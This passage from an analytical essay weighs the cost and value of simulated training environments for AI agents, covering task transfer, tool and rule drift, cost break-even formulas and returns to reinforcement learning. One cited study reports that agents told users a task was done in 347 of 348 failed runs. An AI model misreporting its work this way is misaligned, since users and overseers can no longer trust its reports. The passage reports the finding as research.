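$$q = C + (1 - C)\,t$$

and it completes a ten-task job with probability $q^{10}$.

| Kinds simulated | Work covered | Jobs completed, no transfer | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% | 6% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 2% | 17% | 52% |
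| 100,000 | 84% | 17% | 43% | 72% |

A model that has practised 1,000 kinds of task and transfers well completes twice as many jobs as one that has practised 100,000 and doesn't transfer at all. If varied practice raises *t*, a laboratory might do better to simulate a varied selection of tasks than to start with the most common and work down. The transfer studies so far don't provide a value for *t*, and *t* is probably lower for rare, local tasks than for common ones that have not been simulated.

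The model probably underestimates how many jobs the AI can complete, because it treats the ten tasks as independent. A bookkeeper's tasks resemble one another, so a laboratory that has simulated some of them has probably simulated most of the others. In the extreme case where it has simulated either all or none of each job's tasks, an AI trained on 84% of tasks can complete 84% of jobs.

The result also depends heavily on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If it falls slightly faster, as one over rank to the power 1.2, the top 100,000 kinds cover 96.5% of work and the model completes 70% of jobs without any transfer. With a power of 0.8, those kinds cover 61% of work and the model completes fewer than 1% of jobs. Finding out which power is closer to the truth would take a large survey of what people do at work, in far more detail than O*NET's task lists.

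Dwarkesh Patel expected learning from deployment to have diminishing returns. He wondered whether consulting has such a long tail that the millionth agent would see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. In the same model, under the original assumptions, if a million agents had each done one task, about 15% of the next tasks would still be of a kind none of them had seen. After ten million tasks, the share would fall below 3%.

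## Keeping simulated work up to date

An environment can lose its training value over time even if nobody changes its code. The toy model leaves out this loss, called *staleness*, because it assumes that a kind of task stays covered once a laboratory has simulated it. Staleness has three separate causes.

A simulated job can become outdated when the real software or rules change. For example, an accounting program might rename a field, or a company might lower the amount above which procurement has to approve an invoice. The job can also change while the software stays the same. If suppliers start sending invoices in a format that the ledger matches automatically, clerks will spend their day on disputes, and a model that practices three-way matching will be preparing for work that few people still do. Tasks can also become too easy as models improve, because a model learns nothing more from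 a task it passes on every attempt.

| What has changed | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Software or rules | The model passes in simulation but fails at work | Update the copy, or train the model to cope with change |
| The job | The model passes, but employers need something else | Get new tasks from people who do the job |
| The model | Nearly every rollout passes | Make the tasks harder, or drop them |

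An environment can have any one of these problems without the others. An exact copy of the current version of Odoo is useless for training if the model already matches every invoice correctly. A copy of a five-year-old version may still be hard enough to train on, but the model will learn to use menus that have since moved. An outdated copy is easier to miss because the pass rate still looks normal.

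### How much changed tools hurt

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast tools change on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Across 515 servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1% by the latest version. The researchers also checked a set of remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. MCP dates only from 2024, so an established accounting program probably changes much more slowly.

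An AI model then rewrote 123 servers in up to five rounds, for example by adding a price filter to a search for train tickets. Agents attempted the same 201 tasks before and after the changes, and an AI judge scored the results out of ten. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, a drop of 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost the same level but fell by only 5.3%. Adding tools lowered scores the most, and removing them had little effect. Some of the drop may therefore come from having more tools to choose from, which would also make the tasks harder for an agent that had never seen the old version.

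Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, came closer to testing stale training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores, with 13 tools such as "Go" and "Take". Then they changed the tools but not the chores. In a mild update, they only changed names, so that "Go" became "NavigateTo". In a larger one, they also merged the 13 tools into five, so that to go somewhere the agent had to call "ReceptacleControl" with "navigate_to" as the action. The agent saw the new definitions in both cases.

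The model coped with the renaming, but after the merger its success rate fell by 47.8 percentage points if it had trained with one-line descriptions of the tools. If it had trained with detailed descriptions, plus reminders of which tools it could use and what it was carrying, the rate fell by only 17.3 points, from 86.9% to 69.6%. The reminder about usable tools helped little without the detailed descriptions, and a model with only that reminder still lost 45.2 points. The model with one-line descriptions got the format wrong in 81% of its calls, often by inventing plausible names such as "GoToLocation".

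Those figures are for a variant of GRPO that also rewards individual steps. With ordinary GRPO and one-line descriptions, the model trained on the old version succeeded at only 2.7% of tasks after the merger, compared with 13.5% for the same model without training.

Training by imitation can make a model even more dependent on the specific tools it trained with. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 14 billion weights that had learned from recorded sessions. It scored 61.2 on WebShop, the simulated online shop. When they renamed the shop's actions and fully described each one, the model scored 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. Agents trained this way often kept using the old names. The score of a 70-billion-weight version also fell sharply, while GPT-3.5, which had not been trained this way, scored slightly higher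 with the new names. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserves more accuracy than imitation when a tool changes only on the surface.

Newer models seem less affected by interface changes. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found that rewording the tool descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 1.3 points and renaming the parameters lowered it by 0.7. Adding a tool that resembled the right one lowered it by 4.7. They also looked at 11 entries in the official change logs of Stripe and Notion. Six matched their rewordings and renamings, three resembled adding or merging tools, and two were restructurings too large for their test. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, but it suggests that the mild changes they tested are fairly typical. Nobody outside the laboratories can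 say how a leading model that has practised in thousands of environments would react to larger changes.

### When an update helps

Software companies usually change a program to make it easier to use, which can also help agents. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave two models the same 255 tasks in four successive releases of six desktop programs, which the agents operated through code. Both models scored higher with the newest release than with the oldest in all six programs. In QGIS, a program for making maps, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to colour countries by GDP in bands of equal width. In the old release, an agent had to build eleven bands itself, whereas the new release has a single operation that creates them.

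To check their findings on real software, Liu and colleagues ran 86 tasks on 50 older server versions. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on these, compared with 7.56 on current versions. Because the older versions had the lower scores, the comparison doesn't show that updating a tool makes agents worse at using it, although they take it as confirmation that tool changes cause trouble.

Simulated work also becomes outdated when software improves, but this is harder to notice. A model that practised in the old QGIS might still succeed in the new one by building eleven bands by hand. The developer would see a correct map, and the only sign of a problem would be the wasted steps.

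### Changed rules and changed jobs

A changed rule is harder to notice than a changed tool, because the ledger will still accept an invoice that the new rule sends to procurement. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) describes a test of this problem. A company updates its policies in stages, and the agent has to find the current ones among superseded versions, abandoned drafts and office chat. It then gets support tickets about new, changed and unchanged rules. The tickets about unchanged rules show whether an update has made the agent worse at something it used to get right.

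*PolicyBank* (2026) starts from customer-service tasks that four leading models consistently failed because the written policy left something out. Each task comes with related ones to test whether the agent has corrected its understanding. Both designs would also work for training. A model that always practises under one fixed policy can earn full marks by memorising it, without learning to read the policy at its next employer.

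Changes in the job itself have attracted less study. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists shifts in users' tasks, preferences and expertise among five things that change around a deployed agent, but estimates of how fast these shifts happen are hard to find. AI may speed them up. For example, once agents match the routine invoices, bookkeepers are left with the difficult ones, and employers want help with those. No automatic check will detect this, because the simulated ledger still balances and the grader still works, so the builder has to ask bookkeepers what they did last week.

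### Tasks that models outgrow

WorkBench, a test of office work from 2024, shows how a fixed set of tasks can become too easy as models improve. Its 690 tasks use a simulated calendar, inbox, customer database, project board and set of website statistics, and the date is always 30 November 2023. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that the best agent in March 2024, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks, and that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in June 2026. Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%.

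Part of the apparent progress came from repairing the test. Some tasks were worded "more than" when their answers had been worked out for "less than". Another required the agent to postpone a meeting by two hours, which would have broken the rule in its instructions against meetings after 6 p.m., and a model that refused got no credit. When Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both versions under the same conditions, it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the corrected one. The fairest comparison is therefore between 57% and 97.7%, a rise of about 70%, rather than the rough doubling in completion that they describe. Even that may overstate the progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in pretraining.

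Tasks that a model passes 97.7% of the time are nearly useless for training it. If every task had that pass rate, about 69% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain no failures. But GPT-5.4-nano completes only 48.6% of the tasks, so the same simulated office could still train a small model. The repairs also suggest that builders should check whether a model's remaining failures come from faulty tasks before concluding that it has more to learn, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of failures as the model masters the sound ones.

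The usual response is to make the tasks harder. Halluminate's Jerry Wu told Shao that the complexity of his company's financial environments has to roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging the leading models. This estimate comes from a supplier, which would benefit if laboratories had to keep buying. Complexity also has no agreed unit, and can mean longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files. Taken literally, the estimate implies that environments must become about three to four times as complex every year. If files were the only measure, a deal with 160 files would need roughly 450 to 640 a year later.

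Real acquisitions don't grow at that rate, and neither do a bookkeeper's duties. If a model can do the whole job in a faithful simulation, the developer no longer needs the simulation for training, but can keep it to test whether later versions still have the skill. Ever harder tasks make sense for a laboratory that wants a more capable model in general, but for a particular job they are worth building only while the simulation is easier than the real work, as WorkBench is, with its inbox of 500 emails.

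### Updating the copy

When software changes, the simulated environment can be updated to match. For Odoo, a builder can install the new release and rerun every task's reference solution. Tasks whose solutions now fail need repair. For an imitation of a closed product, someone has to notice each change and copy it, which adds a running cost to every such environment.

Automation can take over some of this work. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent an environment as a network of data fields and the tools that lead from one to another. To introduce instalment payments in a simulated online shop, their system adds the loan records, eligibility checks and checkout tools together, then writes and tests the code and generates tasks that fit the new version. From one shop it produced 200 linked versions and 3,000 tasks. Li and colleagues built the system for testing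 agents. Because an AI model invents the changes, a person or another program would still have to find out what the real shop had changed in order to keep a training environment current.

### Training for change

A developer can instead vary the interface during training, so that the model learns to read the tool definitions it is given. Bai and colleagues did this with their 18 harnesses. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) replaced tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01", shuffled the tools and added a worse version of each one, such as a deprecated version. They then tested models on kinds of change that the training had not included, such as typos in the request or a cheaper tool with an unfamiliar name.

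They also tried adding a penalty for inconsistency. The model sees the same request under two interfaces, and training discourages it from choosing differently between equivalent tools. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{changed}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

The two *p*'s are the model's probabilities for each tool under the two interfaces, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how much the difference counts. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two small Qwen models.

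| Training | 3B, original tools | 3B, unseen changes | 4B, original tools | 4B, unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interface | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Varied interfaces | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Varied, with the penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Varying the interface during training doesn't reduce accuracy on the original tools, and it recovers much of the accuracy lost when the tools change. The penalty recovers a little more. For the 3-billion-weight model, much of the gain comes from the neutral labels, which raise the accuracy of the model trained on one interface to 49.5% under the same changes, but they lower accuracy for the larger model. Most of these tests also involved a single request, so they don't show how well the method works in long jobs.

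Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, found that training a model on some kinds of problems also helped it somewhat with another kind. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but not on errors that occur while a tool is running, such as a time-out or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The model still recovered about 27% of the accuracy that a conventionally trained model lost to such errors, apparently because it had learned to try again.

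Variation helps only if the model can encounter it. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for more varied environments, count two environments as different only if some way of acting would lead to different observations or feedback. Rewriting the database behind a simulated ledger doesn't give the model practice in adapting if every screen and message stays the same. However varied the training is, it can't teach the model a particular company's new threshold.

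### Reading the documentation at work

An agent could look up that threshold, or a field's new name, when it needs it. This takes no retraining, but agents often don't do it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models schedule events in a simulated calendar, among other tasks. The field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The calendar accepted requests with the wrong name but stored the event without participants.

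Agents could find complete documentation with a single search. Those new to such a task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of change, but those that had just completed a similar task on the other version succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. At most 6% of these experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, and in 347 of 348 failed runs the agent told the user that the job was done. The agents' experience came from earlier in the conversation rather than from training, so this is indirect evidence about training. But a model that has practised with the old calendar thousands of times may be at least as likely to act without checking the documentation.

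Documentation also has gaps. It may say that priority is a number from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is the most urgent. In tests of four changes to what a number meant, where the documentation gave only the number's range, new agents succeeded 63% of the time and agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. Announcing the update barely helped. Telling the agent to read the documentation worked only if the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the stored result afterwards worked, but it took more than twice as many model calls.

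Ordinary software can catch the more visible mistakes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program that checks each call against the current tool definition and sends the model a list of errors to fix. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% and recovered 19 of the 22 answers that the changes had made wrong. Most of those were visibly invalid calls. The program would not catch a change in what a value means, such as a priority of 1 that used to mean "urgent" and now means the opposite.

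Simulated practice could make agents more careful here. A builder could change a field between two tasks without warning and have the grader inspect the stored event. An agent that repeated its old call would fail, and one that read the definition or checked its work would earn the reward.

### Releasing models more often

The remaining remedy is to retrain more often. Suppose tasks change at a steady rate λ, so that after *t* years a share $e^{-\lambda t}$ is still as it was. If the developer releases a newly trained model every *T* years, and the environments are already *D* years old at release, the average share of tasks out of date is

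$$S = 1 - e^{-\lambda D}\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

If tasks changed at an invented rate of 0.4 a year, about a third would change within a year. With a release every six months and no delay, 9% of tasks would be out of date on average. But a laboratory needs time to build the environments, train the model and test it.

| Time between releases | No delay | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay |
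|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 6 months | 9% | 18% | 26% |
| 3 months | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 1 month | 2% | 11% | 19% |

When these shares are small, *S* is roughly λ(*D* + *T*/2), so cutting the delay by one month helps about as much as cutting the interval by two months. Monthly releases therefore help little if the environments are half a year old.

A model may still succeed at a task that is out of date. If 18% of tasks are out of date and the success rate on each drops by the 17.3 points that Kim and colleagues measured with detailed tool descriptions, the average success rate falls by about 3 points. With the 47.8-point drop they measured with one-line descriptions, it falls by about 9. A developer that trains its models to handle change can therefore retrain them less often.

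The rate of change matters even more. If tasks changed as fast as the remote MCP servers stopped working, λ would be about 1.5, and around 30% of tasks would be out of date with releases every six months and no delay. For something that changes about once a month, such as a price list, a model released monthly with a three-month delay would be wrong about 97% of the time, so it would do better to look the price up.

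Frequent retraining resembles learning slowly from the world, with the developer noticing what has changed. When a program changes, someone at the laboratory or its supplier updates the simulated copy, and the next model's weights reflect the change. A customer might see the agent make a mistake in March and no longer make it by September. This is at least partly learning on the job if the update was based on records of the agents' own failures, and practice in advance if it was based on the software company's release notes.

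Either way, it covers different changes from those a clerk learns. A new menu in Odoo affects thousands of customers, so some will complain and the developer will probably hear of it. The $25,000 rule affects one company, which may never share its records. Even if it did, the developer couldn't usefully train that number into weights that also serve other customers, because it would be wrong for most of them.

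## Costing one training run for everyone against learning in each deployment

A developer pays once to train a skill into a model's weights, however many customers later use it. If an agent learns the skill on the job instead, the cost recurs at every company unless the agent's copies can share what they learn. Whether a skill is worth training in advance therefore depends on how many companies will use it and how much each would otherwise spend teaching it.

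### Prices of tasks, copies and computation

Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. One founder called $20,000 rare but possible, and prices that high come up mainly for very complex programming tasks. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier also sell to other laboratories.

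Running the model in the environment also costs money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much. They work at Mechanize, which sells programming environments. They assumed that each attempt at a task takes 500,000 tokens, that a developer runs 64 attempts, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price xAI charged for the output of its model Grok 4. They used the selling price because a laboratory that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell that capacity to customers. One training run then costs

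$$500{,}000 \times \frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = 480 \text{ dollars per task}$$

Laboratories use a task in several research and production runs. With five uses, the computation comes to $2,400.

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast made in August 2025, when attempts at the most demanding tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens and were expected to grow fivefold in a year. At 100,000 tokens, the lifetime cost falls to $480. The selling price may also overstate the cost, since it includes any profit and a laboratory can't always sell all its spare capacity.

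Erdil and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on a task and then spend thousands running it. They predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, typical prices were still lower. Mechanize would profit if laboratories followed its advice, but the argument is reasonable for tasks with faulty graders, because they take as much computation to run as tasks with sound graders.

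### What laboratories spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Whether it did so is not public. Individual contracts are much smaller. A founder told Barber and Denain that contracts often reach seven figures per quarter, and a researcher had seen some worth $300,000 to $500,000. Computation costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

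Newer figures mix environments with other kinds of data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Some of that buys environments, but there is no separate estimate of how much. Constantin reports that Citi and Hercules are financing micro1's plan to spend $1 billion on company records, which are raw material rather than finished environments. Investors have also valued Fleet, a two-year-old startup that sells finished environments such as copies of Salesforce and Excel, at $750 million, according to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. The discussion at Anthropic is still the best public indication of what one laboratory might spend on environments alone.

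### The break-even point

Let *F* be the fixed cost of teaching a skill in advance, and ℓ the cost of learning it in one deployment, meaning one company's use of the agent. Over *N* deployments, learning on the job costs *N*ℓ. Teaching the skill in advance is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{F}{\ell}$$

Suppose a laboratory buys a $300,000 copy of an accounting program and 200 tasks at $1,000 each, then spends $2,400 on computation for each task, for a total of $980,000. If each company would otherwise spend $50 teaching the agent, perhaps for an hour of a bookkeeper's corrections, the training pays for itself after 19,600 deployments. The $50 is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the agent in each deployment also paid a supplier twice while learning, at a cost of $500, learning on the job would cost $550 per deployment and the training would pay for itself after about 1,800 deployments.

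The next table keeps the $50 and varies the environment. Every row includes $2,400 of computation per task.

| What the laboratory uses | Fixed cost | Deployments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple website copy, 50 tasks at $200 | $150,000 | 3,000 |
| Faithful copy, 200 tasks at $1,000 | $980,000 | 19,600 |
| The same, at four to five times the price for exclusive rights | $2.5–3.0 million | 50,000–60,000 |
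| AI-generated environment, 200 tasks, nearly free | $480,000 | 9,600 |

Song and colleagues generated environments for about a dollar each, but this only halves the number of deployments needed in the example, because the model's practice still costs money. If an environment lasts, customers of several model generations can share its cost. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as a one-time purchase that a laboratory reuses for later models.

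A skill that only one company uses never reaches the break-even point. Even ten cheap tasks built around the biologist's slides would cost $26,000, not counting the environment. Her laboratory counts as one deployment no matter how many copies of the agent it runs, because they can all read the same notes.

The formula assumes that the agent can learn the skill at work. If it can't, ℓ has no finite value, and the laboratory should compare the cost of training with what customers would pay for the skill. An environment might then be worth buying for a few hundred customers. Judging by the results of *Continual Learning Exam*, agents probably still can't learn many skills at work.

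### Upkeep, local skills and the price of notes

A more realistic calculation has to include repairs to the environment as software and jobs change. It should also count only what rehearsal can save. If 40% of what an agent needs to learn at a company is specific to that company, the agent has to learn that part at work anyway. And an agent that keeps what it learned in notes has to read them again and again. Over *Y* years, teaching in advance is cheaper when

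$$N > \frac{F + uY}{a\ell + kY}$$

Here *u* is the yearly cost of upkeep, *a* is the share of the learning common to many employers, and *k* is what one company pays each year for its agent to carry that common part in notes.

If 60% of the learning is common across companies and notes cost nothing to use, the laboratory saves only $30 per company. If the $980,000 environment also costs $200,000 a year to maintain for two years, the laboratory needs 46,000 deployments to break even, more than twice as many as before.

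But notes cost money to use, because each time an agent takes a step, it processes the whole session so far, including any notes. Providers discount text they have recently processed and stored, but the charges add up. *Cost Rollup*, an itemised bill for a project in which one agent directed 58 others, lists a total of $3,879. Of this, $1,596 was for rereading stored text at $1.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the price for new text. Storing the text cost almost as much as rereading it, and everything the agents wrote made up about a fifth of the bill. Most of the stored text was presumably the agents' own work in progress rather than notes, so the bill illustrates the cost of context in general.

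At that price, 5,000 tokens of notes, or roughly ten pages, would cost 75 cents to reread in a 100-step session. With one session on each of 250 working days a year, the company would spend about $188 a year, or $375 over two years, on rereading what the agent had learned for $50. Including this in the formula lowers the break-even point from 46,000 deployments to about 3,400. If the model cost a tenth as much to run, the break-even point would be about 20,000.

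Companies can save money by loading only the notes an agent needs for the current invoice. The notes may also be much shorter than ten pages, particularly if the agent already knows the trade. Patel argues that an agent learning from more and more users can't keep adding to the text it carries, partly because that text takes up memory. But a few local rules cost very little. A 20-word note about the $25,000 threshold would cost about a dollar a year at these prices.

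Computation is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, for example, the model o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

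Cheaper computation lowers the cost of both practice and notes, but human labour does not get cheaper in the same way. In the original example, if computation were free and a bookkeeper still spent $50 worth of time on corrections, the laboratory would need 10,000 deployments to recover the $500,000 cost of the software copy and the tasks. The comparison would then be mainly between the time experts spend writing tasks and the time employees spend correcting agents.

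### When copies share what they learn

The strongest objection to all these sums is that they count the cost of the same lesson once for every company. A developer can copy a model's weights, whereas a human bookkeeper can't transfer her experience to a stranger at another firm. Dwarkesh Patel reports a suggestion by Millidge that agents might learn on the job and send what they learned back to a central model, which would be trained on all of it in batches.

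Suppose the agent has to learn a skill at *m* companies before the developer has enough records to train it into the shared weights, and this training costs *D*. The total is *m*ℓ + *D*, no matter how many other companies use the skill afterwards. Rehearsal therefore has to beat the cheaper of two alternatives:

$$F < \min(N\ell,\; m\ell + D)$$

If 1,000 companies each spend $50 and the shared training costs $100,000, the skill costs $150,000 in total, even if a million companies use the agent. Rehearsal costs $980,000, so having more than 19,600 deployments no longer justifies building the environment. Rehearsal is cheaper only if the agent has to learn at more than 17,600 companies before the lesson can be shared.

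Nobody knows what *m* would be for office work, but existing examples suggest it could be large. Patel describes Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and keeps improving at this one skill by learning which predictions people accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. Patel thinks such products have had to teach the same thing across millions of users because changing the weights takes so much data. This method wouldn't work for a skill that a thousand companies use once a month.

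On the other hand, much of the learning might cost almost nothing extra. Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes to serving users, and that work currently does little to improve the model. The agents will be matching invoices anyway, so if clerks correct their mistakes in the normal course of work, the developer can use those corrections to improve the model without paying an expert to invent the task.

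Early customers would still bear the mistakes, and 1,000 real companies might each have to recover a mistaken payment. They would also have to wait for the next version of the model to benefit from what the others had learned. A cautious developer might therefore train the model on a skill in simulation until mistakes are rare, and use deployment records for the rest.

Privacy concerns and contracts can rule out sharing what agents learn at one company with others. It matters little if a few companies refuse to let a developer train on their records, because they can still use a model that has learned from other companies. But companies in the same field tend to refuse for the same reasons. If nearly every hospital forbids training on its billing records, hospitals benefit little from what agents learn at the others, and a simulated hospital may be the only way to spread the cost of training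 among them.

Buying permission could also be expensive. The lowest broker's offer that WIRED saw was $350,000. At that price, records from 1,000 companies would cost $350 million, hundreds of times as much as the example environment. Those offers were for large archives that could teach many skills, and a customer might let a developer learn from its invoices in exchange for a small discount. But the example with 1,000 companies only works if permission is nearly free.

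For a skill that can't leave the company, Patel suggests a more speculative option he calls dreaming, in which the agent would build its own simulation of one user's work and train in it. At the $480 per run that Erdil and colleagues estimated, practising 20 tasks once each would cost $9,600. That would be far too much to spend on a rule that fits in a note, but it might make sense for a difficult skill that a company uses every day. The company would then be paying for rehearsal after deployment, which would make rehearsal harder to distinguish from learning on the job.

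### Rehearsing every major occupation

A LessWrong reader asked what it would cost to train AI on simulations of every major job, and the prices above are enough for a rough estimate. The middle column below is based on 1,000 tasks per occupation because Surge used that many for one job in its simulated computer shop. The high column is based on 10,000, which is closer to the number used for programming. DeepSeek, for example, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for one model, according to Kourabi and Patel. The low column leaves out more than half of O*NET's 923 occupations, on the assumption that they are mostly physical or too small to matter.

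| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 400 | 923 | 923 |
| Software copies per occupation | 2 at $20,000 | 3 at $300,000 | 10 at $300,000 |
| Tasks per occupation | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Price of a task | $200 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Computation per task | $480 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Cost per occupation | $176,000 | $4.3 million | $47 million |
| **Total** | **$70 million** | **$4.0 billion** | **$43 billion** |

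The low estimate of $200 per task is hard to believe. If a task takes 17 hours to write, as in *TheAgentCompany*, that works out to about $12 an hour, too little to hire a lawyer or an accountant. The middle estimate works out to about $59 an hour, before the supplier's margin. Sharing copies of common software between occupations could save at most $0.8 billion of the $4 billion, because the tasks and computation cost far more than the software.

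A leading laboratory could afford the middle estimate. It is four times what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year and about a fifth of OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026. If a third of the material needed replacing each year, upkeep would add about $1.3 billion annually. Even the high estimate might be affordable if it were spread over several years or shared among several laboratories that bought the same non-exclusive environments. Finding enough qualified people to write and check up to nine million tasks may be harder than finding the money.

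The benefit of that spending is less clear. Training on a thousand tasks in Surge's shop raised the model's pass rate there from 25% to 37%, so the middle estimate might pay for a round of practice in each occupation and still leave the model far from competent. Covering every occupation also might not cover the long tail of tasks. The toy model of the economy had a million kinds of task. Without transfer between them, each would need its own environment. At $980,000 each, these would cost $980 billion, close to the trillion dollars that Patel imagined laboratories spending.

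### Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning

All these estimates treat the computation per task as fixed, but a model might need far more practice to become reliable. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that extra reinforcement learning gives very poor returns. He started from two graphs OpenAI had published of o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition as OpenAI increased either the computation for reinforcement learning or the computation the finished model used to think about each problem.

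Multiplying the thinking by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying the training by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the gain from training was about half as large, Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in thinking. Results for o3 and GPT-5 seemed to fit the same pattern.

He then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Earlier research suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking to get the same benefit as from one of these steps. Reinforcement learning takes twice as many factors of ten, so matching one step would require about a million times as much of it:

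$$10^{2 \times 3} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Reinforcement learning had still been inexpensive to scale up, because laboratories started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase between o1 and o3 might have raised the total cost of training by less than a tenth. But xAI's Grok 4 had apparently used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and another tenfold increase from there would make training 5.5 times as expensive overall. A millionfold increase would require five new data centres for every chip in xAI's huge existing one. Ord thought that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that pretraining had already stalled. Laboratories would then have to rely on longer thinking, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

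Dwarkesh Patel cited this estimate in December 2025 as a reason to doubt optimistic forecasts. If it applied to office work, the middle estimate above, which includes $2.4 million of computation per occupation, would be far too low. Based on the slope of the o1 graph, raising a pass rate from 37% to 70% would take about 100 times as much computation, or $240 million per occupation and more than $220 billion in all. But one graph of mathematics scores is weak evidence for these figures, since pass rates on office tasks may rise much faster or more slowly.

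In February 2026, Epoch AI objected that the data were too limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the slopes came from a handful of points. Methods had also improved. In one published comparison, run at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computation. If the slope doubled for large models too, Ord's million would shrink to a thousand, and the cost of the extra practice in the example would fall from $220 billion to about $22 billion.

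The results of 2026 contradicted Ord's premise that pretraining was stuck. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that it has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But the record partly supports Ord's description of the earlier period, because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

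Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text. It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than bigger training runs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same graph plotted against training computation.

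The evidence on reinforcement learning itself is more favourable than Ord's estimate, but doesn't refute it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ord had already accepted that the early gains were large and cheap, so this comparison can't test his prediction about later gains.

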